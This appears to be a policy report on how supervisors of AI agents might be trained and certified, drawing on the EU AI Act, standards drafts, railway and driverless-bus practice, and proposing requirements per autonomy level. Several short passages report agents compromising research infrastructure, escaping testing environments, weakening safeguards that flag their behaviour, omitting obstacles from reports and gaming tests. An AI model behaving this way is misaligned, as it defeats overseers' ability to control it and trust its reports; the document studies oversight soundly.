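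Neither group has to comply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the high-risk rules, partly because the technical standards were late. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed purposes and from 2 August 2028 to the products. Systems on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A company that installs recruitment software in 2026 might therefore use it for years without these rules requiring a competent person to oversee it.

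Whether an AI agent is high-risk under the EU AI Act depends on what the organisation uses it for. Working with little human input does not by itself make it high-risk. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, from an association of privacy professionals, contrasts a chatbot that answers employees' general questions with a system that ranks job applicants. A coding agent that clears old test files would normally be outside both high-risk groups, even if it could destroy the company's main product. The Act also leaves AI in trains, road vehicles and, since the 2026 amendment, machinery mostly to the laws on those products.

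### Article 14: what the system must let a person do

Article 14 mainly regulates design. The provider must build a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, and must deliver it in a form that enables them to do five things. The table compares these abilities, as listed in the current text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, with a supervisor's five tasks described earlier (setting up, monitoring, interrupting, taking over and restoring service).

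| What the overseer must be able to do | Closest supervisory task |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies | Setting up and monitoring |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Monitoring |
| Interpret the output correctly | Monitoring |
| Decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Setting up and interrupting, with some restoring |
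| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Interrupting |

Article 14 largely omits the skill of taking over a task from the AI. This matters little when a recruiter overrides a ranking, because the recruiter can invite a different applicant. But if someone stops an agent halfway through moving a database, a person may have to finish the move by hand or undo it, and Article 14 does not require the provider to prepare anyone for that work. The requirement for a safe state helps, since it should make providers work out in advance where their system can stop without causing more damage.

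The provision on automation bias is also weak, because it only requires the provider to enable overseers to remain aware of the bias. A warning in the manual might satisfy it, but in the Berlin experiments a warning protected students much less than seeing their computer aid fail did. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal implications of naming this psychological tendency in legislation.

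Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face from a camera against a database. Before the deployer acts on a match, at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must each confirm it separately. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. A second person can catch a mistake the first one missed, but two people with the same poor training may well accept the same false match.

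### Article 26: competent people, but no definition of competence

Article 26(2) requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). The list rightly includes authority and support, because a trained person may lack the power to stop a system, and someone with both training and power may still need more time, better information or a colleague to consult.

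But the article doesn't set a standard for any of these things. The deployer can decide what competence is necessary, whether to test it and how often to retest it. It must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, and those logs could show that an overseer approved every recommendation in a month. But the deployer does not have to keep a record of any assessment of the overseer.

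Some of this freedom is justified. A doctor who checks insulin doses needs different knowledge from a bank employee who checks credit scores, and one examination for both would probably test little that mattered to either. However, to prove a breach, an authority must first establish what competence was necessary for that system. The vagueness could also harm a careful deployer, which would have no agreed standard to point to if its overseer missed a serious error.

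According to IAPP, teams in practice point to an organisational chart and assume it is enough. A chart can show who is responsible for a system and perhaps who has authority over it, but it doesn't show whether that person could recognise a wrong output.

### Article 4: AI literacy for everyone else

Article 4 concerns AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge people need to use AI in an informed way and understand its risks. It applies to all providers and deployers, whether or not their systems are high-risk. It is the only one of these three articles relevant to someone supervising an ordinary coding agent.

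The 2026 amendment weakened this duty. Organisations previously had to take measures to ensure a sufficient level of literacy among their staff. Now they must take measures to support the development of that literacy, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The European Parliament and Council said that a strict obligation did not suit every kind of organisation and burdened smaller companies in particular.

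That seems reasonable for a shop that uses a chatbot to write product descriptions, but less reasonable for a company that lets an agent change its payment system. Article 4 gives both the same duty. Still, the amendment may have reduced safety only slightly, because general AI literacy is a poor substitute for competence at a particular task. For example, doctors trained in AI literacy still did worse when ChatGPT's suggestions contained serious errors.

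*AI literacy*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, explains that the new text of Article 4 does not require a standard course, an external certificate, an AI officer or regular advance checks by the authorities. The regulator still recommends that organisations record the content and length of their training and who took part, evaluate whether it worked, and offer refreshers when systems or their uses change. It warns that a lack of AI literacy can count as a breach of the duty of care, particularly if it leads to harm.

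A commercial certificate in AI oversight is optional under Article 4 of the AI Act, and its value depends on how candidates are tested. A multiple-choice exam on the Act can test knowledge of the law without testing whether someone would notice that an agent was about to delete the wrong folder. An employer should ask whether candidates had to find errors in a working system, whether that system resembled the employer's own, and how many candidates failed.

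### Guidance from Spain

The most practical official advice on testing overseers comes from Spain's AI supervisory agency. Its non-binding guide to Article 14 (AESIA, 2025) recommends that providers build a "forced error" mode into their systems. The system then deliberately produces some wrong outputs, or seeded faults, and the deployer checks how people respond. The deployer uses this mode before the system goes into service and as a training exercise.

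In one of the agency's examples, an insulin pump proposes an unsuitable dose based on abnormal blood values, and the doctor must recognise the problem, mark the dose as wrong and enter the right one. This is a much better test than asking the doctor to define automation bias, because it covers both noticing the error and correcting it. It also lets people see the system fail before they rely on it, an experience that made the Berlin students more careful.

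AESIA would allow forced errors only in test environments, since an error in live use could cause real harm. The restriction is sensible for an insulin pump, but it means people will usually know they are being tested. The agency does not specify the number of errors, the pass mark or how often to repeat the exercise. It recommends that training include an evaluation, and that deployers be especially attentive whenever a new version of the model or its data arrives. An overseer who learned the old version's typical mistakes may not recognise those of the new one.

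Some of the guide's other advice could make oversight worse. For high-risk uses, AESIA usually recommends that a person approve each action, even when there are many, rather than review them afterwards, because harm to people's rights may be hard to reverse. But if a system proposes 400 actions a day and each takes 30 seconds to check, checking them all takes 3 hours and 20 minutes. Someone who finds almost no errors is likely to start approving actions without looking properly, much as people searching pictures for rare objects stopped too soon. Approving every action is safer when there are few actions or the system can pick out those that could do serious damage.

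### The draft European standard

Under the AI Act, a provider that follows an officially recognised European standard can presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. This presumption can cover Article 14, but not the deployer's duty under Article 26 to choose competent people.

The standards committee originally planned to cover human oversight, logging and transparency together in EN 18229-1. In *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, that part now covers only logging. Human oversight has a separate draft, prEN 18229-3, which DIN published on 7 August 2026, with a public enquiry until 7 October.

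The draft distinguishes three kinds of oversight: continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and review after the event. According to DIN's list of its contents, it also covers the time available to react, overload, testing for automation bias, and training material for overseers. The time available affects what competence an overseer needs, since a person with ten seconds to react can't look things up the way a person with two days to review a loan decision can.

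However, the standard's only heading on competency requirements concerns people who review biometric identifications. DIN says the standard is primarily for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, so it may not give other employers a way to assess their own staff.

An earlier plan might have helped them. In February 2026, before the committee split the standard, VDE's *Human oversight for high-risk AI systems* (2026) reported that the instructions supplied with a system would include competency requirements for the deployer's overseers. VDE is a German engineering association that sells advice on these rules. The provider is well placed to write such requirements because it knows how its system tends to fail. But it has a reason to set them low, since a product that only a specialist can oversee is harder to sell, so an authority or an independent assessor would need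 to check them.

The amended Act requires the European Commission to issue guidelines on Articles 14 and 26. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) explain which systems count as high-risk and leave the duties of providers and deployers to later guidelines. Like the Spanish guide, these draft guidelines are not binding. The international draft ISO/IEC 42105 also gives guidance on human oversight, and its public enquiry ran until February 2026, according to DIN's *Information technology* (2025).

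Europe's standards bodies are willing to define competence for a job in AI. CEN-CENELEC's draft *Competence requirements for professional AI ethicists* (2025) does so for people who work on the ethics of AI systems, which is a different job from supervising a system in operation.

### Checklists and tests of performance

Even with a clear standard, an authority would have to decide what evidence to accept. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two approaches, checklists and empirical tests. An auditor using a checklist might confirm that the overseer has received adequate training and a warning about automation bias, and that the system has a stop button. In an empirical test, overseers would monitor the system for a set period while researchers recorded whether they noticed errors, stepped in when necessary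 and corrected the output accurately.

Checklists are cheap, familiar to auditors and easy to apply across many companies. They are also good at revealing plain omissions, such as a missing stop button. But an organisation can satisfy every item and still have ineffective oversight. It is also hard to decide which items to include, because a list could cover skills, working hours and job design in endless detail. If the items are vague, almost any arrangement can pass, since a company can always argue afterwards that its approach was the best available.

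An empirical test provides direct evidence of whether oversight works, and can show which display or training course works better. But it requires time and people who know how to run such studies. The results may not carry over to another workplace, and an update to the AI system or a change of staff may make them outdated. Some errors are difficult to score. If a hiring system produces a ranking that is fair by one definition and unfair by another, researchers can't simply record whether the overseer caught the mistake.

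Testing individual overseers well takes a long time. Suppose an employer shows each overseer ten seeded faults and requires them to catch at least nine. Someone who catches 95% of faults in the long run would pass about 91% of the time, but someone who catches only 80% would still pass about 38% of the time. With 40 faults and a pass mark of 36, the weaker overseer's chance of passing falls to about 8%, while the stronger one's rises to about 95%. But if one output in 20 contains a fault and each output takes a minute to check, the longer test lasts more than 13 hours, compared with 3 hours and 20 minutes for the shorter one.

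Testing the whole oversight arrangement is easier than testing each overseer. If 20 overseers each face ten faults, the employer has 200 results. That is enough to tell whether oversight is catching most errors, which may be all an authority needs to judge compliance. It is not enough to rank the individuals reliably, and certifying one person requires more evidence about that person.

Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with empirical tests, for instance by adding a test when a checklist gives unclear results. But a checklist can also give a clear result that is wrong. Metrorail's internal audit reported full compliance for a month in which the safety commission later found incomplete exam forms. It would be better to require performance tests wherever a missed error could do serious harm, regardless of the checklist result, and to use checklists for the rest. Their short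 position paper has no data of its own, so it doesn't establish how often the two methods would disagree.

### Supervisors of driverless road vehicles

Road traffic law in some countries already defines a legal role for people who supervise automated vehicles. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving calls this role "technical supervision" and gives it to a natural person who can deactivate the vehicle and authorise it to carry out a manoeuvre. The job is narrower than driving and resembles that of a railway controller who decides whether a stopped train may continue.

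Since 2023 Japan has allowed vehicles to operate without a driver under approved conditions, which it calls Level 4 operation. A designated supervisor of automated operation either rides in the vehicle or monitors it remotely. At a symposium in June 2025, Yukio Takenaka, the managing director of the bus company Iyotetsu, described the company's driverless bus in Matsuyama. It runs about 800 metres between a railway station and a ferry port, at up to 35 km/h. The supervisor rides on board and also helps passengers. Staff at the depot watch by video as well, although the law does not require it.

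The person on board still has to drive sometimes. The bus has 12 seats, and passengers must be seated during automatic operation, so the person on board has to switch to manual when a thirteenth passenger gets on. As a precaution, the company also has its staff drive manually when it is dark in the morning and evening. These trips keep the staff in practice, as manual running does for Metrorail's operators, but they also mean that staff must be able to drive the bus as well as monitor it.

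Iyotetsu plans to move its supervisors from the bus to a remote control room and then have one person monitor several routes. Takenaka considers the second step necessary for any real saving in labour. The government is encouraging it too. An official from MLIT, Japan's transport ministry, told the symposium that from the 2025 financial year the ministry's subsidies would focus on high-quality services, such as those with large buses or taxis, and on those where one person monitors several vehicles.

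The supervisor's job will then be quite different. Illegally parked lorries have often blocked the Matsuyama bus, and it cannot interpret another driver's signal to go ahead. A person on board can deal with such problems one at a time, but a remote supervisor may face two at once. Suppose each bus needs five minutes of help every four hours. Someone monitoring ten buses would spend an average of 12.5 minutes per hour helping them, so roughly one call in five would arrive while they were helping another bus.

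A legal limit on the number of vehicles per person would be simple to enforce, but the right number depends on how often the vehicles need help and how long they can safely wait for it. If the buses called for help half as often, the same person could look after 20 of them with about the same risk of overlapping calls. A regulator could instead approve a number for each service after a trial, and require a new trial if the vehicles, the route or the control room changed. The Japanese ministry was planning something similar for operations managers, a separate role in transport companies. For the time being, it would review how many managers each company needed when the company applied.

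## Which lessons from railways apply to AI agents?

Railway certification depends on several features of trains. A train does much the same job every day and can usually stop safely. A separate system enforces its speed limits, its equipment changes slowly, and its failures are generally visible. AI agents share only some of these features, and the differences affect what supervisors of AI agents need to know and how often employers should test those supervisors.

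### A fixed task

An automatic train runs on a known line, so a railway can list nearly everything the person on board might have to do. Some AI agents also have narrow jobs, such as issuing refunds under a written policy. But a general-purpose agent can repair a payment system and then draft a contract, and it may be much better at one than the other. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, a research organisation that measures AI abilities, expects the length of task that AI can complete to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work.

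Agents' success rates differ widely between kinds of work, even within one company. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives OpenAI's estimates of how often agents succeeded without human help from August to mid-October 2026. They did so in 79% of tasks that involved watching training runs, the long computations that produce a new model, but in 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that delivers a finished model's answers to users. Someone who had supervised only the first kind of work could easily trust the agent too much with the second. A certificate should therefore name the kinds of work it covers.

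Supervisors' training also depends on how much of the work people still do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents finished 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Researchers may have changed what they delegated, so better agents may not explain the whole increase.

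Google DeepMind found that about 88% of code changes needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). This can't be compared directly with OpenAI's figures, partly because a contribution might be most of the code or a single line. But people at both companies still had to help with much of the work.

For now, this favours the railway strategy of maintaining the supervisor's own skill over the other railway strategy, removing the task. Supervisors who often step in for an agent need to be able to do its work, and they get practice each time they do. If agents eventually needed help with only one task in fifty, employers would have to schedule that practice.

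### A safe way to stop

Many agents can stop as safely as a train. If a coding agent works on a separate copy of a project, its supervisor can halt it and throw the copy away. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, estimated that only 0.8% of the actions agents took through the company's developer interface were irreversible (for example, emailing a customer). Anthropic used its own model to classify the actions, so the figure is approximate.

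Even so, an agent that takes 500 actions a day would take four irreversible ones at that rate, and stopping it afterwards would not undo them. The supervisor has to identify such actions before the work starts and require approval for them. Someone qualified only to stop an agent could supervise one working on a disposable copy, but not one that sends money.

Stopping can also be disruptive. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that on 20 July 2026, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI shut down a service it used for training. It paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the scores it receives, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy.

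A junior supervisor might well hesitate before causing that kind of delay, just as a GoA2.5 attendant might hesitate to stop a train. Employers would have to accept some unnecessary stops, and say so in advance.

### Protection outside the agent's control

The nearest equivalent to automatic train protection is software or hardware that limits an agent from outside. Cross (2026), in *Google's 77.9% Agent Win vs. NVIDIA's Safety Push*, describes one such platform, which the chip company NVIDIA launched in September 2026. It runs outside the agent's software, partly on separate hardware, and can quarantine a rogue agent within milliseconds. Where such limits work, a supervisor's mistake does less damage, and an employer could reasonably accept a narrower qualification.

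However, agents can sometimes get around their limits or change them. Train drivers never have to consider this, because trains do not alter their own speed limits. California has sued OpenAI, alleging that agents escaped their testing environments in at least 80 incidents. EconoTimes also reports that OpenAI said two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour.

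Somebody therefore has to confirm that the limits are still in force, without relying on what the agent reports, and the agent should not hold the passwords needed to change them. In a large company, security specialists should probably do this checking, since few supervisors could test the limits properly. The supervisor should at least know whom to call and be able to cut off the agent's access.

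Protection also enforces only the rules someone has written down. Software can block any payment above £10,000, but it may not detect that a £900 refund is going to the wrong customer. Catching that error remains the supervisor's responsibility, much as spotting a child on the line remains the GoA2 driver's.

### Equipment that changes slowly

Retraining drivers for each new type of vehicle is practical because railways keep their trains for decades. AI companies replace their models much faster. According to *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026), Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November 2026. On 26 October, OpenAI's leading models came from two generations, GPT-6 and GPT-6.1 (Willison, 2026), and GPT-6.2 followed in November.

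The pace of model releases may increase further. Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent progress (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Under a three-year renewal cycle, a supervisor could work with a dozen or more models between examinations.

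A new model can also be as good as the old one or better in most ways, but worse in one that matters to its supervisor. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November 2026, reports that these models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether they behave as intended. They took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. A supervisor who had learned to expect the older model to report a missing file might miss the problem when the newer one didn't report it.

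Employers could test lasting knowledge at long intervals, and test knowledge of a particular model with a short exercise whenever they change models. An accountant's understanding of tax lasts for years unless the law changes, and good checking habits may last as well, but knowledge of a model's typical mistakes may be out of date within weeks. With four model changes a year and a half-hour exercise for each, a supervisor would spend two hours a year on these exercises. Employers can limit the number of changes by skipping some releases.

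### Failures that people can see

People on board can see when a train overruns a platform, but an agent's work may look complete even when the agent has failed. Suppose an agent summarises a company's contracts but cannot open one of the files, and does not mention this. The supervisor will find nothing wrong with the summary unless they compare it with the list of contracts. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduced such omissions, but did not say the instructions eliminated them. Supervisors therefore need practice at finding what is missing from a report, as well as what is wrong in it.

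Work that looks expert can also contain hidden errors. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published a large set of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it, and it revised 14 others, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

For some work, even qualified people disagree about what counts as a failure. In *TASTE*, published in August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton tested judgement with 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. The task was to choose the proposal in each pair that experts had labelled as better. The best AI model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and the researchers estimated that humans would agree 77% of the time.

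This makes it hard to set a pass mark. If an exam contained 20 such pairs and required 16 correct answers, someone who agreed with the experts 77% of the time in the long run would fail about half the time. With a pass mark of 13, about 93% of such people would pass, but so would 13% of people who guessed every answer. An examiner could use only pairs on which the experts clearly agreed, but those are probably the easiest.

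In one respect, supervisors are easier to test with agents than with trains. An employer can record an agent's whole session, insert a fault and give the same session to 50 supervisors. A railway needs a simulator or an empty stretch of track to do anything similar.

### How people supervise agents now

The Anthropic study also found that new users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, let it work without approval of each action in about 20% of sessions. Users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They did so in about 9% of turns, where a turn is a stretch of the agent's work in response to one message, compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times.

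Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, from approving actions one by one to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. That may be an improvement, because frequent approvals easily become automatic. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode*, a post from March 2026, that users approved 93% of the agent's permission requests, most of which were presumably harmless.

Neither figure measures how many harmful actions people missed. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they give the agent harder tasks, and people who had bad results may have stopped using it. The Docklands attendant whose train derailed had also kept in practice. An employer therefore shouldn't treat a high interruption rate or long experience as proof of competence.

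Experiments can show more directly whether people notice errors. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), He, Demartini and Gadiraju had 248 people work with an agent that planned and carried out everyday tasks, such as booking flights. People easily trusted flawed plans that looked plausible. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested a new way to display the steps of an agent that operates a computer. People found errors faster with it and felt more confident, but their final judgements were not meaningfully more accurate. A training course could easily have the same effect, so an assessor should count the errors a candidate finds and ignore the candidate's confidence.

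Many supervisors also have several agents to watch. The Rundown AI reports that more than two-thirds of OpenAI's researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents running at once. Each day, the average researcher's agents did the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays. A researcher who spent eight hours only checking that work would have about ten and a half minutes for each hour of it.

Reviewing has become the slow part of software development too. Google says that AI generates 75% of its new code, which developers then review (The Decoder, *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*). Boonstra (2026), an engineer at Google, writes that the bottleneck has moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it.

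There is much less evidence on how good these reviews are. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) observes that earlier research on coding agents mainly examined productivity and acceptance rates and left human review largely unexplored. Nobody yet knows what share of serious errors a typical supervisor catches, so an employer that wants a realistic pass mark will have to measure its own staff first.

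### Work that the supervisor cannot understand

All of this assumes that the supervisor could recognise an error by looking carefully enough. A train driver can, because the driver also knows how to do the equipment's job. But an agent may produce a proof, a drug design or a large program that its supervisor cannot follow. Critics can argue that a certificate is then worthless, because nobody can competently check work they do not understand.

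One reply is that checking work can be much easier than doing it. Most people could not find the two large prime numbers whose product is a given 40-digit number, but anyone with a suitable calculator can check a proposed answer. Mathematicians can use Lean, a program that verifies each logical step of a proof written in its language, so a supervisor can rely on the proof without following every step. About 45% of the papers OpenAI released in October came with computer-checkable proof code, according to a November 2026 post by the Xena Project, which promotes computer-checked mathematics.

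The supervisor still has to understand what the agent has proved. Suppose someone asks for a program that sorts a list of customers, and the agent proves that the program's output is always in alphabetical order. A program that deletes every name would meet this condition, because an empty list is in order. The supervisor must notice that the agent should also prove that no customer is lost. Ordinary software tests have further weaknesses. They cover only the cases someone thought of, and an agent that can see the tests may write code that passes them without doing the job. For much office work, such as advising a client whether to sue, no proof or decisive test exists.

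Supervisors can also use a second AI system to help check the first. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) tested a version of this. People answered questions about a story they could not read, while two AI systems that had read it argued for different answers. People chose correctly 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. This is encouraging, but the story contained the answer, and people could see which of the debaters' quotations really came from it. A supervisor judging a new drug design has no such text to rely on.

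Help from AI may also become less reliable as the supervised system gets stronger. *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (Engels et al., 2025) studied four games in which weaker AI systems oversaw stronger ones. It considered a gap of 400 points on the Elo scale used to rate chess players, at which the stronger side would be expected to win about 91% of ordinary games. At that gap, it estimated that oversight would succeed about 52% of the time in a debate game, but only 9% to 14% of the time in the other three. These percentages do not apply directly to human supervisors, because the games were between AI systems.

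AI assistants can also have poor judgement. When Sarah Wang repeated the *TASTE* test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. A supervisor who relied on one of them to compare research proposals would do no better than chance. An employer that provides an AI assistant should therefore assess the supervisor and the assistant together, and include cases where the assistant is wrong.

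The remaining option is to delegate only work that the supervisor can check. An accountant might supervise an agent that prepares tax returns but not one that rewrites the accounting software. The employer could also limit the size of each piece of work. Boonstra describes an enormous set of code changes that came from days of work on one feature. Even a reviewer who understood every line might struggle to judge the whole.

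Such limits prevent employers from using some of what agents can do, so employers will be tempted to relax them, especially if their competitors do. Supervisors may also fail to recognise that a task is beyond them. Dividing a large task into parts that people can check helps only partly, because an error may lie in how the parts fit together.

The objection rules out certifying someone to supervise whatever an agent does, but not certifying them for particular tasks and the tools for checking them. An examiner cannot certify anyone to supervise work that nobody can check even with those tools. The employer then has to decide whether to use the agent for that work at all, and naming a supervisor would not make that decision any safer.

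### Sorting the lessons

The table sorts the main rail practices by how well they suit AI agents.

| Rail practice | Result for AI agents | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Certify people for particular vehicles and lines | Carries over, with kinds of task in place of lines | Agents' abilities vary widely between tasks |
| Let trainees deal with realistic failures | Carries over | Employers can insert faults into recorded sessions |
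| Check the examiners and their records | Carries over | An employer short of supervisors has the same reason to pass weak candidates |
| Renew certificates at fixed intervals | Needs changing | A model may change several times between renewals |
| Let some staff stop the system but not operate it | Needs changing | This is safe only if the work is reversible and outside limits hold |
| Rely on separate protection | Needs changing | Somebody has to check that the agent has not weakened it |
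| Expect a qualified person to be able to do the machine's job | Fails for some work | An agent may do work that no available person can do |
| Issue one general licence for the occupation | Fails | The tasks have too little in common |

The first row is the most useful for an employer starting now, since naming the tasks a person may supervise requires no new technology or law. The last row needs a caveat, because some professions already have public licences that could certify part of a supervisor's competence. A doctor's licence is evidence of medical knowledge, so a hospital would have to test only whether the doctor can supervise its particular agent. This resembles the EU's division between a train driver's licence and an employer's certificate. Programmers generally have no such licence, so their employers would have to test their knowledge of programming as well.

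## What should supervisors of AI agents have to demonstrate at each level of autonomy?

A certificate for supervising AI agents should state both the kind of work the agent does and how much it may do alone. Someone who can correct a payment drafted by an agent may not be ready to supervise an agent that sends the money itself.

Nobody has established what a supervisor of AI agents needs to know. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) lists qualification standards for meaningful oversight among the questions researchers have yet to test. The requirements proposed here are therefore inferred from evidence about train drivers, pilots, doctors and programmers, and employers would have to test whether they work.

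### Five levels of autonomy

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) provides a useful scale that names each level after the user's role. At level 1, the user is an operator who plans and does the work and calls on the agent for help. At level 2, the user is a collaborator who shares the planning and work with the agent and can take over any part of the agent's work at any time.

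At level 3 the agent leads and the user is a consultant, who answers questions and asks for changes but may have no way to take control. At level 4 the user is an approver. The agent contacts the user only when it is stuck or needs permission for a consequential action. At level 5 the user is an observer, who can read the agent's log and press an emergency off-switch.

Feng and colleagues treat the level of autonomy as a design choice, separate from the agent's ability. A company could run the same agent at level 2 for contracts and level 4 for expense claims, much as one train can run at different grades of automation on different stretches of line.

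### Requirements for each level

| Level and role | Tasks | Knowledge | Practical test | Recent practice | What voids the certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, operator | Plan and do the work; check the agent's suggestions | The job itself | Do the job without AI, then correct faulty suggestions | Normal work | A year away from the job |
| 2, collaborator | Divide the work; take over any part | The job, and which parts the agent does badly | Finish a job the agent has left half done | One complete job without AI every three months | Six months away, or a new kind of task |
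| 3, consultant | Set the aim; answer questions; review the result | The job, and what a complete result contains | Find errors and omissions in finished work | One complete job without AI every three months; seeded faults every month | Six months away, a new kind of task, or a new model until the supervisor completes a short exercise |
| 4, approver | Set limits; approve or reject actions; stop the agent; repair damage | The job, which actions are irreversible, and what evidence each approval needs | Pass a full seeded-fault exam at working speed, then stop the agent and recover | Seeded faults every week; a recovery drill every three months | Three months away, wider permissions, more agents, or a new model until the supervisor completes a short exercise |
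| 5, observer | Watch logs and alarms; shut the agent down; restore service | The job, normal patterns of activity, and how to carry on without the agent | Find an abnormal pattern in a long log, shut down and restore service | A full shutdown exercise every three months | Three months away, or any significant change to the agent's model, tools or surroundings |

Supervisors should have to demonstrate knowledge of the job at every level because it seems to help people find errors. *Looks Fine to Me* reports an experiment in which 36 people used a coding agent that sometimes produced code that passed the checks they could run but had a hidden defect. Beginners in the programming language fixed 17% of these defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the figures are rough. Experience with AI agents made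 no measurable difference.

The practice intervals are judgements. Performance fell below 80% within six months on each of the skill-decay curves compared earlier, so a three-month interval leaves some margin.

### One accountant at five levels

For example, an accountant might pay the suppliers of a chain of shops. At level 1, she decides which invoices to pay and asks an agent to fill in the payment forms. She has each invoice in front of her, so a wrong amount is fairly easy to spot. Her accountancy training covers most of what she needs. The test would include some forms with mistakes, such as a supplier's old bank account.

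At level 2, the agent enters the routine invoices while the supervisor handles the disputed ones. She keeps all her bookkeeping skills and must also learn to take over work she did not start. In the test, the agent stops after 23 of 40 invoices. She must find out which ones it has entered and finish the rest without entering any twice.

At level 3 the agent prepares a list of the whole week's payments and asks about anything unclear, such as two invoices for the same amount from one supplier. The supervisor can send the list back with comments, and she still makes the payments herself. She no longer takes over in the middle of a job, but she now has to notice missing payments, such as one to a supplier the agent has forgotten. She can find these only by comparing the list with the company's orders and deliveries.

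Level 4 is the biggest step, because the agent now sends money. The accountant sets the agent's limits in advance. It may pay known suppliers up to £2,000 without asking, but needs her approval for larger sums and new bank accounts. She stops reviewing the full weekly list and has to learn to set limits, judge single payments quickly and recover from a bad one.

Her level 3 certificate should not cover this work. *Delegation Rights* (2026) similarly argues that certifying an agent to compare products should not automatically give it permission to pay for them.

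For the level 4 test, the agent might ask to pay £18,400 into a supplier's new bank account and report that it has verified the change. The supervisor passes only if she calls the supplier, on a number already on file, before approving the payment. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) explains that a human check does little if the person receives the wrong evidence or arrives after the consequential step. Next, the examiner would let a bad payment through, and the supervisor would have to stop the agent, call the bank and look for other payments to the same account.

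At level 5 the agent makes all payments without the supervisor's approval, and she can only read its log and switch it off. She has to recognise suspicious patterns, such as a run of payments to an account opened last week, and keep suppliers paid while the agent is off.

Even an excellent observer can prevent little of the damage. If the agent makes one payment a minute and she reads the log once an hour, 60 bad payments could go out before she sees the first. At an average of £800 each, that is £48,000. A cap on hourly spending would protect the company far better than more training. Feng and colleagues think the risks of level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases, and that is probably true of payments.

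She needs to know bookkeeping at every level. At level 5, a colleague could make the manual payments after a shutdown, as a railway can send a driver to a GoA2.5 train, but the colleague would then need the regular practice.

### Published proposals and certificates

Feng and colleagues also propose certificates, but for agents. An outside body would test an agent and certify the highest level at which it may operate. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly recommends relaxing approval requirements as an agent shows that it is reliable.

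An agent and its supervisor need separate certification. A reliable agent still makes some errors, which its approver may miss by not reading the requests. Even a very good approver is no reason to let an unreliable agent send money. If an agent qualifies for level 4 but its supervisor only for level 3, the company should run the agent at level 3.

The closest proposal for testing people concerns cars that drive themselves in traffic jams. In *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?*, Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues put eight professional driving assessors in a car that appeared to drive itself but had a hidden driver. The assessors were allowed to stop watching the road, but they generally kept watching and took control 43 times without a request from the system.

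Bazilinskyy and colleagues argue that candidates should demonstrate active supervision and vehicle control before they are allowed to look away. Requiring the accountant to pay invoices without AI follows the same reasoning. But the study's description of how eight experts behaved does not establish that people who pass such a test are safer afterwards.

The US Federal Aviation Administration has proposed requiring staff who oversee drones flying out of sight to have five hours' experience with the particular make and model in the previous 12 months, according to DroneXL's *New FAA Drone Rules Part 108 Explained* (2025). Tying experience to the model is sensible, but 12 months looks too long for AI agents, since someone could qualify with five hours from 11 months ago and none since.

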